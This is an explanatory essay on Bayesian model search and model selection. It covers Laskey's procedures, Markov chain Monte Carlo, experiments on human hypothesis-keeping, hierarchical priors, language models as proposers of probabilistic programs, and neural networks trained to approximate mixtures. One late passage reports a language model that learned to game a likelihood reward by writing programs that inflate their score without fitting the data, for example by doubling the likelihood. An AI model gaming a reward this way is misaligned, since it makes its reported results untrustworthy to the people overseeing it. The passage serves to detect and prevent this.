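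Laskey notes that the procedure behaves somewhat like science as the historian Thomas Kuhn described it. An agent that mostly draws alternatives resembling its current model makes small improvements for a long time, and keeps the model despite some observations that the model makes improbable. Occasionally it draws a very different model that explains those anomalies and has a reasonable prior. It then switches at once and starts making small improvements to the new model. Laskey does not present the procedure as optimal or as an account of how people think.

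### Why the forecasts converge

Laskey proved that this agent's forecasts approach the true probabilities if one of the candidates is true and the agent draws every candidate infinitely often. The full mixture's forecasts approach them too, so in the long run an agent that keeps two models predicts as well as one that averages over the whole list.

The proof starts from the ratio of a false model's likelihood to the true model's. If the false model is the 0.5 coin and the true model is the 0.7 coin, a head multiplies the ratio by 5/7 and a tail by 5/3. Heads have a probability of 0.7, so the expected multiplier is 0.7 × 5/7 + 0.3 × 5/3 = 1. The same holds for any false model that gives the outcomes probabilities summing to 1. The ratio's expected value after the next observation therefore equals its current value. Such a sequence is a martingale, and a martingale that can't go below zero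 converges to a limit with probability 1.

If the limit is above zero, the multipliers must approach 1, which means that the false model's forecasts become the same as the true model's. Otherwise the limit is zero. For the coins it has to be zero, because the multiplier is always 5/7 or 5/3. (The expected ratio stays at 1 only because of very rare records on which the ratio is enormous.)

A model's posterior probability is its prior times this ratio, divided by the sum of the same products for all the models. That sum can't fall below the true model's prior, so the posterior probabilities converge too, and any model whose posterior has a limit above zero ends up forecasting like the true one. If the list is finite, every posterior eventually gets so close to its limit that the models with the highest limit have higher posteriors than all the others. The agent draws every model infinitely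 often, so it must draw one of these top models after that point. It will then keep that model or exchange it only for another that forecasts equally well in the long run. Laskey assumes a finite list because the argument depends on every posterior being near its limit at the same time. Each model on the list can still be a whole model class that learns its parameters from the data.

The condition on the draws is weak enough that the chance of drawing the true model can shrink over time, as long as it doesn't shrink too quickly. If the chance at step t is 1/(t + 1), the agent will draw the true model infinitely often. If the chance is 1/(t + 1)², there is an even chance that the agent never draws it.

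The theorem gives no estimate of how long convergence takes, and Laskey remarks that real forecasters cannot wait forever. How well they do depends mainly on where their alternative models come from. An agent that can diagnose what is wrong with its current model, or ask a language model for plausible candidates, may find a good model much sooner than one that draws candidates blindly.

The agent must also go back through the entire record to score each new alternative, which takes about half a million predictions over the first 1,000 steps. Laskey suggests that the procedure is more realistic for a group. If each model belongs to a different adviser who keeps a running score, the agent can rely on one adviser, interview another at each step, and never have to look at old data.

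### Forgetting old observations

A solitary agent could instead judge models only on future observations. In Laskey's second procedure, search and revise with forgetting, the agent compares its current model with an alternative over a trial period of k observations. It multiplies each model's prior by its likelihood on those k observations alone, keeps the model with the higher product, then draws a new alternative and starts another trial. The agent needs only enough memory to compare two models.

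This agent never settles. Laskey assumes that the process producing the data doesn't change and that no model gives any outcome a probability of zero. Then a false model always has some chance of winning a trial by luck, however often the true model has won before. In the long run the agent spends a fixed proportion of its time with each model. That proportion depends on the length of the trials, as the three coins show. In this table, the real chance of heads is again 0.7, and the agent draws each alternative with a probability of 1/3:

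| Tosses per trial | Long-run share of trials with 0.7 as the current model | Average tosses to reach 0.7 from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 4 |
| 10 | 62% | 41 |
| 50 | 91% | 157 |
| 100 | 98% | 303 |

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. In a trial of ten tosses, the 0.5 model fits better than the 0.7 model whenever there are six heads or fewer, which happens 35% of the time. Longer trials make this error rarer, but an agent that starts with a bad model also keeps it for longer.

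Laskey therefore suggests starting with short trials and gradually lengthening them. Laskey expects a suitable schedule to make the forecasts converge, but leaves the proof for another paper. Lengthening the trials works for the three coins, because if they last 10, 20, 30 tosses and so on, the chance of an upset falls so quickly that the agent can expect only a finite number of upsets and eventually keeps the 0.7 model permanently.

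Forgetting also gives the priors more influence than they should have. Suppose the 0.5 model starts with ten times the prior weight of the 0.7 model. An agent that remembers every toss will on average have enough evidence to overcome this advantage after about 28 tosses. The forgetful agent applies the tenfold advantage again in every trial. If each trial has ten tosses, the 0.7 model can displace the 0.5 model only when at least nine land heads, which has a probability of 15%.

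If the world is changing, though, old observations can mislead, and Laskey notes that the forgetful agent may do better than the one that remembers.

### Sometimes accepting a worse model

Both procedures always keep the model that scores higher, which can mislead an agent when the record leaves several models plausible. Suppose ten tosses give six heads. The posterior probabilities of the 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 models are 8.3%, 46.4% and 45.3%. An agent that searches greedily will end up with the 0.5 model and ignore the 0.7 model, which is almost as probable.

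Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of search methods that visit each model in proportion to its posterior probability. The best-known version comes from a 1953 paper by the physicist Nicholas Metropolis and four colleagues, which the statistician W. K. Hastings later generalised. The agent holds a current model M and proposes an alternative M′. It accepts the alternative with probability

min(1, [P(D | M′) × P(M′) × q(M | M′)] / [P(D | M) × P(M) × q(M′ | M)])

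Here q(M′ | M) is the probability of proposing M′ when M is the current model. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, the q terms cancel, and the rule compares the same two products as Laskey's. The agent then always accepts a more probable model, and accepts one that is a tenth as probable as the current model one time in ten.

With six heads in ten tosses, an agent at 0.5 accepts a proposed move to 0.7 with probability 0.98 and a move to 0.3 with probability 0.18. It always accepts a move from 0.3 to 0.5. To see why the visits match the posterior, imagine many agents spread across the three models in proportion to their posterior probabilities, which are 0.464 for 0.5 and 0.083 for 0.3. Moves from 0.5 to 0.3 occur in proportion to 0.464 × 0.18 = 0.083, and moves back in proportion to 0.083 × 1, so the two flows cancel. The same is true of the other pairs, so the proportions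 don't change.

The agent can then average the forecasts of the models it visits. Over many visits, this average approaches a 0.57 chance of heads on the next toss, the same as the full mixture, whereas the greedy agent forecasts 0.5. As the record of tosses grows and nearly all the posterior probability shifts to one model, the two agents' forecasts converge.

Accepting worse models also helps an agent that can make only small changes at each step. Suppose changing one part of a model makes it 100 times less probable, and then changing another part makes it 1,000 times more probable. A greedy agent that changes one part at a time won't make the first change. An agent using the Metropolis rule accepts it once in every 100 proposals, on average. Laskey's agent can also reach the more probable model, but only if it sometimes draws a model that differs in both parts.

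Searching this way is useful for models with a structure, such as diagrams of what causes what, because the number of possible diagrams grows quickly with the number of variables. Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2017), in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, note that three variables allow 25 causal diagrams without loops, four allow 543 and five allow 29,281. One method, Gibbs sampling, reconsiders the link between just two variables at a time. The link can point either way or be absent, so the agent compares at most three diagrams. It then picks one at random according to their probabilities, given the other links. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which treats human judgement as a form of sampling, mentions that one attraction of such methods is that they need only local knowledge of the posterior.

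The guarantee again holds only in the long run. The first models visited depend on where the agent started, and consecutive models are so alike that 1,000 visits may be only as informative as a far smaller number of independent samples. The agent must also score every proposed model on the whole record, as Laskey's first agent does.

### Evidence that people keep one model

In *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014) proposed that people keep a hypothesis while it predicts well and draw another when it fails. In their main version of the rule, the chance that the learner keeps the current hypothesis equals the probability of the latest observation under that hypothesis. Otherwise the learner draws a hypothesis from the posterior, and may draw the same one again.

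A group of learners who follow this rule will match the Bayesian posterior even though each holds only one hypothesis. Suppose 300 people start out evenly divided among the three coin models and then see a head. Of the 100 people holding each model, 30 keep the 0.3 model, 50 keep the 0.5 model and 70 keep the 0.7 model. The other 150 people each draw a model from the new posterior of 20%, 33% and 47%, which adds another 30, 50 and 70. The totals are 60, 100 and 140, in the same proportions as the posterior.

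Group averages therefore can't distinguish this rule from one where people draw afresh from the posterior after every observation. Bonawitz and colleagues looked at whether individuals changed their minds. In their first experiment, 36 children aged four and five and 60 adults guessed which coloured blocks would light up when they touched. A demonstration then eliminated 12 of the 16 possible rules. Of the 15 children whose first guess survived, only two (13%) changed it, compared with the 42% expected from fresh draws. Of the 20 adults whose first guess survived, three (15%) changed it, compared with an expected 62%.

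In the second experiment, red blocks activated a machine five times out of six, green blocks three times and blue blocks once. Participants watched a block with no colour being tried four times and guessed its colour after each trial. The rule of keeping a hypothesis fitted the adults' guesses better than fresh draws did, with a log-likelihood 36 higher, while fresh draws fitted the children's guesses better, with a log-likelihood 20 higher.

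Bonawitz and colleagues suspected that children took an adult's repeated question as a hint that their answer was wrong. In a third experiment, a different adult asked the question each time, without knowing the child's earlier guesses. The children's guesses now better fitted the rule of keeping a hypothesis, by 28. This supports the explanation, but it also shows how easily the social setting can change which method of inference children appear to use.

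Another experiment tested whether people forget, as Laskey's second agent does. Twenty adults saw an unknown block activate the machine eight times, fail twice, and activate it twice more. More than 90% kept guessing red after the failures. The group's guesses correlated at 0.91 with the Bayesian posterior for the whole record, but at only 0.05 with a version of the rule that used just the last two observations. However, the task required little memory, since a tally of successes and failures was enough.

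The rule saves some work because the learner draws a new hypothesis only when the current one fails. But each draw still requires sampling from the posterior given all the evidence, which is hard. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that the learner could use Markov chain Monte Carlo to do this.

Bramley and colleagues built their account around how a learner finds the next hypothesis. They drew on the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared people revising their theories to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, plank by plank. In their model, a learner holds one causal diagram. After each new observation, the learner reconsiders a few links, one at a time, using only the evidence seen since the diagram last changed. If the diagram changes again, the learner forgets that evidence and keeps only the new diagram, which roughly summarizes everything forgotten. This partly addresses the problem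 with Laskey's forgetful agent, which keeps only the identity of the winning model when it compares that model with a new rival.

To test this, Bramley and colleagues analysed three experiments with 370 people. Participants investigated devices with three or four components, some of which caused others to switch on, though not reliably. They could fix any component on or off, watch the rest, and then draw the causal links they thought were there. In one experiment with 120 people, the drawing disappeared after every test, so that participants couldn't leave it unchanged out of laziness. On four-component devices, which have six possible links, they still changed only 1.7 links on average between drawings. Drawings sampled independently from the posterior would have differed by 2.9 links on average, and random drawings by 4.0.

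The rebuilding model fitted the combined data best. In its best fits, people typically reconsidered between one and two links after each test. People also favoured the most probable state of a link more strongly than Gibbs sampling would. The model raises the probabilities of a link's three states to a power, where a power of 1 gives ordinary sampling and a very high power gives greedy search. The median powers in the three experiments were 6, 4 and 9.2. If the states' probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a power of 6 would give the most probable one a 98% chance of being chosen. So most participants seem to have been closer to Laskey's greedy rule than to Markov chain Monte Carlo, at least when choosing the state of a single link.

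The rule of keeping a hypothesis until it fails best described 102 people, and the rebuilding model best described 85. Another 80 fitted a cruder rule, which draws a link from any component that is switched on to every component that lights up. This rule treats indirect effects as direct, so if A causes B and B causes C, it also adds a link from A to C. A further 70 people fitted a version of the rebuilding model in which the changes to links are random. That last number may be too high, because when Bramley and colleagues simulated learners who followed the full rebuilding model, the analysis often assigned those learners to the random version.

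Participants' predictions of each test's outcome gave more direct evidence that people hold one model. These predictions followed the participant's own latest diagram more closely than the average over all diagrams, though both relationships were weak.

### Averaging, selecting or sampling between two models

A small set of models lets researchers see which method people use when they could easily consider every model. In *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010) tested 146 people who saw a flash and heard a burst of noise, each lasting 35 milliseconds. The flash and the noise could come from any of five positions, and participants marked where each had come from. The best estimate of the sound's position combines what the person saw and heard if the two have the same cause, but relies on hearing alone if they have separate causes.

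Suppose the evidence gives separate causes a probability of 0.7. The sound's estimated location is 10 degrees to the right under separate causes and 2 degrees to the right under a common cause. Someone who averages the two estimates, weighted by probability, will mark 7.6 degrees. Someone who selects the more probable model will mark 10 degrees every time, while someone who samples a model will mark 10 degrees on 70% of such trials and 2 degrees on the others.

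Each participant completed 525 trials, enough to identify the best-fitting method clearly for 110 of them. Sampling was the best fit for 82 of these people, averaging for 18 and selection for 10. When Wozny and colleagues included every participant, sampling was the best fit for 64%, and averaging and selection for 18% each.

Averaging would minimise the expected squared error in this task, so sampling is not the best method. A long list of models can't explain the sampling either, because there were only two. So the people in the causal learning studies may also have used one hypothesis at a time for some reason other than the difficulty of considering them all.

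People do not always make perceptual decisions by sampling from the posterior. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, presented the same trials twice and counted how often people gave the same answer. Practised observers repeated their answers more often than they would have by sampling. Wozny and colleagues gave their participants only ten practice trials, so their result may not hold for people with more experience.

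### Whether an agent can search for the best model

So far the goal has been to match an ideal agent that considers every model on a list. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* that such an ideal can't guide a real agent. The argument began as a comment on *Embedded World-Models*, a post about agents that are part of the world they are trying to model.

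Many theories of rational belief start with a set of strategies that agents could run. The ideal agent searches the whole set for those that perform best on the evidence, and follows them or their weighted average. But this search is usually not in the set itself. Solomonoff's mixture, for example, averages over computable models but is not computable. Any agent that can be built runs just one strategy from the set. That strategy may include averaging over some models or penalising complexity. The ideal adds only the advantage of doing these things on a scale that no agent can manage. nostalgebraist compares this to advising a chess player to consult all possible players and weight their moves by past performance. A strong player's moves may resemble the result, but the player is not following that advice even approximately.

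One comment on the post also uses chess as an example. A perfect player would examine every possible continuation to the end of the game. That is impossible, but a program that looks a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning plays quite well, and it resembles a cut-down version of the perfect player.

nostalgebraist answers that there are many ways to cut down an ideal, and the ideal can't tell you which of them will work. Two series for π illustrate the point. The first ten terms of 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … add up to 3.04, while the first ten terms of 3 + 4/(2×3×4) − 4/(4×5×6) + … add up to 3.1418. Both series have the same limit, so the limit can't explain why one is so much more accurate after ten terms.

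Laskey's theorem has the same weakness. Every way of drawing alternatives that keeps returning to every model leads to the same forecasts in the end, but some ways could take millions of times longer than others. For example, finding the most probable combination of 30 yes-or-no hypotheses is an NP-hard problem. Laskey's agent doesn't have to solve it in one go, because it compares only two combinations at a time. But if it draws one combination per second at random, it will take 34 years on average to draw a particular one. The theorem provides no reason to expect good forecasts from an agent that has only a few hours.

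The ideal still has practical use, despite the objection. An agent can run search and revise when the list of models is finite and each model takes little computation to score. Comparing this procedure with the mixture showed that its forecasts converge, that forgetting with fixed trial lengths prevents convergence, and that longer trials reduce the damage. An agent could use these results to choose between the procedures, but to choose where its next alternative should come from, it needs some knowledge of which models are likely to be good.

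## Meta-models that supply candidates and their prior weights

An agent can store that knowledge as a meta-model, a model about models. A meta-model replaces the list of candidates with a rule that produces them and gives each a prior weight. Solomonoff's scheme works this way, since tossing a coin for each bit of a program both produces the program and determines its weight. But coin tosses use no knowledge of the subject, so they take about a million attempts on average to produce a particular 20-bit program. A meta-model that draws on experience with similar problems can produce a good candidate much sooner.

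### Bags of marbles

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman imagined a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. They draw a single black marble from a new bag and conclude that the rest of that bag is probably black too. The earlier bags give little evidence of which colour the new bag holds, but they suggest that each bag holds only one colour. Goodman called this kind of general belief an overhypothesis.

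Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned the example into a model with two levels. The lower level contains each bag's proportion of black marbles, θ. The upper level contains two numbers that describe the whole stack. One is β, the average proportion of black marbles across bags. The other is α, which is small if each bag tends to have a single colour and large if every bag resembles the average. The agent doesn't know α or β and learns them from all the bags together. Its belief about a new bag is

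P(θ | D) = ∫∫ P(θ | α, β, D) × P(α, β | D) dα dβ

The first factor is ordinary inference about one bag with α and β held fixed, and the second is inference about the stack from the whole record.

A bag's prior works as if the agent had already drawn α imaginary marbles from it and a fraction β of them were black. After one real black marble, the probability that the next is black is (αβ + 1)/(α + 1). If β is 0.5, this is 0.75 when α is 1 and 0.99 when α is 0.02.

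Kemp and colleagues gave their model 20 marbles from each of 20 bags, ten bags with only black marbles and ten with only white, and then one black marble from a new bag. The model predicted that 99% of the marbles in the new bag were black. A version with α fixed at 1 and β at 0.5 predicted 75%, and would have done so whatever the earlier bags contained.

The agent learns α by comparing marginal likelihoods, as it would for any two models. With β at 0.5, a bag of 20 black marbles has a probability of 0.48 if α is 0.02 and 0.125 if α is 1. Twenty single-coloured bags therefore favour the smaller value by a factor of 3.85²⁰, or about 500 billion.

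How much the agent learns about α depends on how it spreads its observations across bags. Suppose it can draw 64 marbles and always finds a single colour in each bag. Drawing 32 marbles from each of two bags favours an α of 0.02 over 1 by only 23 to one, while drawing two from each of 32 bags favours it by about 7,300 to one. Drawing one from each of 64 bags gives no evidence about α, because a single marble can't show whether others in its bag match. In simulations, Kemp and colleagues likewise found that two marbles per bag was the best way to teach their model that bags are uniform.

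An overhypothesis can also supply candidates that the agent has never seen. If the first marble from a new bag is green, an agent whose list contains only all-black and all-white bags has no candidate that fits. An agent that expects each bag to hold marbles of one colour, and allows for colours it hasn't met, can immediately consider an all-green bag.

Young children seem to learn something similar about names. In an experiment by the psychologist Linda Smith and colleagues, 17-month-olds learned invented names for four categories of objects. Each category had two examples with the same shape but different sizes, textures and colours. After eight weeks of training, the children saw an object from a new category and had to pick which of three others belonged with it. They picked the one with the same shape 70% of the time. The model of Kemp and colleagues also favoured the shape match when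 given the same examples. But it predicts that names shouldn't matter as long as children know which objects belong together. Children who had the same training without names did not extend the shape rule to new categories. Either they hadn't realised that the pairs were categories, or naming matters more than the model predicts.

Shape is a poor guide to substances such as sand, so a second version of the model sorts categories into kinds, each with its own α and β. The number of kinds is not fixed in advance. A new category joins an existing kind with a probability proportional to the number of categories already in it, and always has some chance of starting a new kind. If six categories form two kinds of three, the seventh has a 46% prior probability of joining each kind and an 8% prior probability of starting a third. This rule gives a prior weight to every possible grouping of any number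 of categories.

### Trees, rings and lines

Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008), in *The discovery of structural form*, used a meta-model to choose between kinds of diagram. Biologists arrange species in a tree, while a line from left to right suits politicians better. Each of these is a form, F, and a particular tree or line is a structure, S. The system looks for the pair with the highest posterior probability:

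P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

Each form has a rule that grows structures by repeatedly replacing one point in the diagram with two. In a line, for example, the two new points become neighbours. A flexible form such as a grid can produce many more structures than a line, so each of the grid's structures gets a smaller share of the prior. The system therefore uses a grid only if it explains the data enough better than a line to offset its smaller prior.

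The system found a tree for animal species, a line for the votes of US Supreme Court justices and a ring for colours. It sorted prisoners into separate groups of friends and ranked a troop of monkeys by dominance.

In each case, however, the researchers had already supplied the winning form. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016) made this criticism of the earlier system in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, and proposed searching a much broader set of diagrams with only a general preference for few connections. A tree, a ring or a structure with no name can then emerge from the data without anyone having defined it.

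### Language models as a source of candidates

A language model can propose candidates for almost any problem that someone can describe in words. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, combined one with Stan, a programming language for statistical models. The user describes the problem in a text t, and the language model writes many Stan programs. Each program M is a model class with its own parameters and priors. If z is what the user wants to know, the answer is

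P(z | D, t) = sum over M of P(M | D, t) × P(z | D, M)

where P(M | D, t) ∝ P(M | t) × P(D | M)

The prior P(M | t) is the probability that the language model writes program M after reading the text t. The agent doesn't have to calculate this probability because it draws programs from the language model, so a program that the language model writes twice as often appears twice as often in the average. The agent fits each program to the data and weights it by its marginal likelihood alone.

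In one test, the user had recorded whether it rained on each of 22 days and wanted a forecast for the next day. It had rained on eight of them, including the last three. Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, wrote 1,024 programs, of which 960 were usable (an appendix gives 742). A plain average of their forecasts gave a 0.573 chance of rain. Weighting the forecasts by marginal likelihood raised this to 0.793.

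Most of the programs were of two kinds, and we can score simple versions of both exactly. One kind treats the days as independent. With a uniform prior, it gives the record a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ and the next day a 0.375 chance of rain. The other kind lets each day depend on the one before. Rain had followed rain five times out of seven, so this kind forecasts a (5 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 0.67, chance of rain. It gives the record 16 times the probability that the first does. An equal number of each would give a weighted forecast of 0.65. The figure of 0.793 came almost entirely from a single program of a third kind, which models dependence over several days.

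The wording of the description affects the answer, as it should. Domke gave the language model three accounts of a coin that had landed heads 14 times in 20 flips. In one, the coin had just come from the US mint, and hundreds of programs had priors for the probability of heads concentrated very close to 0.5. Together they outweighed two programs with higher scores. In another, the coin was bent, and the programs allowed a wide range of biases.

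### Good programs that never appear

Domke's hardest problem was to estimate how the density of gold varies along a rod, using tests at different points that each either detected gold or didn't. The language model wrote 16,384 programs. With 30 observations, only 192 programs were usable, and three received almost all the weight. With 150 observations, 71 were usable, one received almost all the weight, and the weighted answer was clearly better than a plain average. In two other problems, about opinion polls and city temperatures, weighting had no obvious benefit.

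Weighting can only choose among the programs that the language model has written. Domke showed that, for a given accuracy, the number of programs needed grows in proportion to

1 + χ² = sum over M of P(M | D, t)² / P(M | t)

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the posterior is from the prior. If the posterior is almost entirely on one program, the sum is about one divided by the chance of drawing that program. Suppose the language model writes it once in 1,000 attempts. A batch of 1,024 programs will then miss it 36% of the time. If the language model writes it once in 100,000 attempts, the batch will miss it 99% of the time.

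If the list of candidates is incomplete, the agent can't detect this from the weights. Writing too many bad programs does much less harm. If 90% of the programs are useless and the rest are in the right proportions, the agent needs ten times as many programs. A language model that proposes candidates should therefore write a wide variety of programs, including some that look unlikely.

In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026) try to find good programs by revising earlier ones instead of drawing each one independently. Their system, ModelSMC, keeps a population of programs that simulate a scientific process. It weights them by marginal likelihood, then copies high-weight programs and drops low-weight ones. A language model then revises some of the programs, using their earlier versions and feedback on how well those versions did. ModelSMC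 has found models with interpretable mechanisms for real data from neuroscience and pharmacology.

Wahl and colleagues proved that an idealised version of ModelSMC approaches the true posterior as the population grows. The theorem assumes exact marginal likelihoods and a language model that can produce every program with nonzero posterior weight. ModelSMC uses estimated likelihoods, and the comments that guide each revision depend on the data. Programs that fit the data therefore appear more often than they would under the prior, and then receive extra weight for fitting the same data. ModelSMC may be good for finding one useful simulator, but its weights are not reliable probabilities.

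*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) corrects for a similar effect. Its agent tries to recover a hidden program by choosing inputs and asking for the outputs. The agent shows a language model the examples so far, so that the programs it proposes are likely to fit them, and then reweights those programs to compensate. It then chooses the next input whose output should best help it identify the right program. On CodeARC, a benchmark for this task, the method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language model alone.

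They also proved a limit on the number of questions. If every answer eliminates programs holding at least half of the remaining probability, and the hidden program has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, the ideal version of the agent stops after at most 20 questions. Drawing that program from the prior would take about a million attempts on average. A low prior weight therefore makes the search much longer but requires only a few more observations. The agent can still stop at the wrong program if that program has more prior weight than the hidden one and gives the right answer to every question the agent asked. Chan and Cotterell found that poorly calibrated priors from the language model limited the method's accuracy.

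### Scores that depend on how a program is written

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends probabilistic programs as a language for scientific theories, partly because a machine can compare them by marginal likelihood. This comparison is harder with thousands of automatically written programs than with two written by hand.

Domke's results appear to contain an example. In one version of the coin problem, some programs had a uniform prior on the coin's bias, and others had a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The exact probability of 14 heads in 20 flips is 0.048 under the uniform prior and 0.057 under the bell curve, so the bell curve should receive about 1.2 times the uniform prior's weight, but it received about 0.3 times.

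The discrepancy is a factor of four, which is the constant in front of the bell curve's formula, 1/(0.1 × √(2π)). Stan's usual notation leaves out such constants because they don't affect inference within one program, but they do affect comparisons between programs. The winning program in the rain problem has 21 noise terms with very wide priors. Leaving out their constants would multiply its score by about 31 for each term, or about 10³¹ in total. The program's dominance, and the forecast of 0.793, may therefore be an artefact of the missing constants.

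Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, found a different problem, which affects even programs with all their constants. Domke's method replaces the marginal likelihood with a lower bound, and the gap between the two depends on how the program is written. Xu compared two programs on a standard data set about the effects of coaching in eight schools. The first draws each school's effect from a bell curve with an unknown mean and spread. The second draws a standardised number for each school, multiplies it by the spread and adds the mean. Both programs express the same model, so they have the same marginal likelihood, but Domke's method gave the second 1.9 times the weight of the first. With artificial data from 64 groups, the ratio was 8.9.

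In tests with a cruder bound, the first form did better on some other models, so always using the second form would not solve the problem. Xu also collected 360 programs from six language models, and the share written in the first form ranged from 0% to 100%. Xu therefore rewrites each program in several ways, checks that the versions are equivalent, and keeps the highest bound, which is the closest to the true value.

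The risk is greater if a language model is also trained on these scores. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small language model for writing programs that gave a high marginal likelihood to three yes-or-no observations. Within a few training steps, it wrote programs that raised the score without fitting the data any better.

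One trick of this kind adds the likelihood to itself, which doubles the score. The program's supposed probabilities for the eight possible records then sum to 2 instead of 1. Without a fixed total, a program can raise the probability of some records without lowering that of others, so the penalty for flexibility disappears. Karwowski and colleagues designed a restricted language in which such programs can't be written. They also wrote a checker for ordinary programs, which rejected all 20 examples of cheating they had collected and accepted an honest program.

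### Where the top-level prior comes from

A meta-model needs a prior too. If the agent learns that prior from a third level, the third level needs one, and so on. Kemp and colleagues accept that the prior at the top has to come from outside the model. They also point out that a single-level model with the right joint prior over all the bags could make the same predictions about the marbles. That prior would look very complicated, because it would have to make the contents of each bag depend on all the others. The two-level model produces that joint prior from simple priors on α and β.

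A designer can also weight candidates separately from proposing them. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), a language model suggests possible rules, and a formula gives shorter rules more weight. The formula differs between tasks. Going from five words to ten divides a rule's weight by about 148 in a task about number concepts, but only by four in Zendo, a game of guessing a hidden rule. Using a formula makes the prior easy to inspect, but someone still had to choose the length penalty for each task.

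Moving the choice up a level helps when many problems share the same upper level. Suppose an agent initially believes that an α of 1 is 1,000 times more probable than an α of 0.02. One bag of 20 black marbles reduces those odds only to about 260 to one, but twenty single-coloured bags reverse them, to about 500 million to one in favour of 0.02. Agents with very different priors on α will therefore agree after enough bags. But with only one bag, choosing a prior on α is just an indirect way of choosing a prior for that bag, and its contents can do little to correct the choice.

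The shared level also has to fit the bags it is applied to. Bags from another stack may have mixed colours, and an agent that applies what it learned from the first stack will be far too confident after drawing one marble. The version that sorts categories into kinds reduces this risk, but it needs enough data from the new stack to distinguish that stack from the first.

A language model's prior falls between these cases. It reflects a huge number of programs and descriptions that people have written, so it contains information from other problems, but the data in a single new problem can't correct it. Twenty coin flips can shift weight between the programs that Llama wrote, but they provide almost no evidence about how often it should write a narrow prior. An agent that used the same language model on hundreds of problems could compare its prior weights with the results and adjust them,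 much as the marble model adjusts α. On a single problem, choosing the language model and prompt takes the place of choosing a prior.

An agent needs several examples of each level to learn about the level above it. It can learn about α from one stack of bags, but it needs a collection of stacks to learn much about how α varies between them. Kemp and colleagues had no such collection, so they fixed the average of the prior on α at 1, and found that other values made little difference to the pattern of their results.

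## Networks that learn to select models from examples

An agent that has worked on hundreds of problems can train a neural network on them to forecast directly, in addition to adjusting the weights of the models it writes out. Given the record for a new problem, the network produces a forecast in one pass, so the agent needs no list of models and no marginal likelihoods. Training takes a great deal of computation, but the agent does it only once and reuses the network for all later problems, an approach called amortised inference.

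### Why training produces the mixture

Take the three coins from the first example, a fair one and two bent ones with a 0.8 and a 0.2 chance of heads. A programmer generates a million training sequences, half of them with the fair coin and a quarter with each bent coin. The network receives the tosses but not the name of the coin. It forecasts every toss from the earlier ones, and training adjusts its parameters to improve its average logarithmic score. (Machine-learning researchers reverse the sign and speak of minimising log loss.)

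Some of the sequences begin with heads, heads, heads, tails. On average, the numbers are:

| Chance of heads | Training sequences | Sequences with this opening | Of these, next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 31,250 | 15,625 |
| 0.8 | 250,000 | 25,600 | 20,480 |
| 0.2 | 250,000 | 1,600 | 320 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 58,450 | 36,425 |

After this opening, the next toss is heads in 36,425 of 58,450 sequences, or 62%. The logarithmic score is best on average when the forecast equals the true frequency, so the network should forecast 0.62. Bayesian averaging gave the same number because each coin's count (third column) is proportional to its prior times its likelihood, which makes its share of these training sequences equal to its posterior probability.

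The same argument works for any set of models. Let m(D) be the mixture's probability for a record D, and q(D) the network's. If the programmer draws a model according to the prior and then a record from that model, records occur with probability m(D). The network's expected log loss is then

average of −log2 q(D) = average of −log2 m(D) + average of log2[m(D)/q(D)]

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network from the mixture, which is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. Minimising log loss therefore moves the network towards the mixture. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, so it can weigh models only while computing a forecast from a record.

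The prior in this scheme is each model's frequency in the training data. The argument also assumes that the network is big enough to represent the mixture and that training finds the right parameters. It covers only the network's forecasts, not how the network arrives at them.

### Random programs as training data

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to imitate Solomonoff's universal mixture in this way. The mixture's forecasts are uncomputable, but sampling from it is easy in principle, by running programs made of random bits and recording their output. Such programs turn up in proportion to their weights in the mixture.

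Some programs never stop, so Grau-Moya and colleagues cut each program off after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output. They proved that the samples approach the universal mixture as such limits increase. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the generator can favour some programs over others and still produce a universal mixture. In their seven-instruction language, favouring some programs gave them 137 times as many interesting ones.

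Since nobody can calculate the ideal forecasts for such data, the researchers also trained networks on sequences from random context trees of depth up to 24, for which context tree weighting computes the exact average. A large transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, matched the exact average on sequences of 256 bits. A large LSTM, an older kind that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary, came close, although neither network had the recursion built in.

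On sequences of 1,024 bits, however, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs did best. A Bayesian mixture should improve with more data. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest that the transformers may have failed because they mark each position in a sequence with a fixed code and were never trained on the codes for positions after 256. A different coding might solve this problem, but the failure shows that the derivation guarantees little about sequences unlike those in training.

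The evidence about the universal mixture itself is weaker. Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks' log loss on program outputs with a limit based on the program that produced each sequence, after removing its useless instructions. The networks' loss was below this limit, but the limit is loose because many other programs can print the same sequence. The result therefore doesn't show how close the networks came to the mixture. Transformers trained on program outputs also did slightly better on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal.

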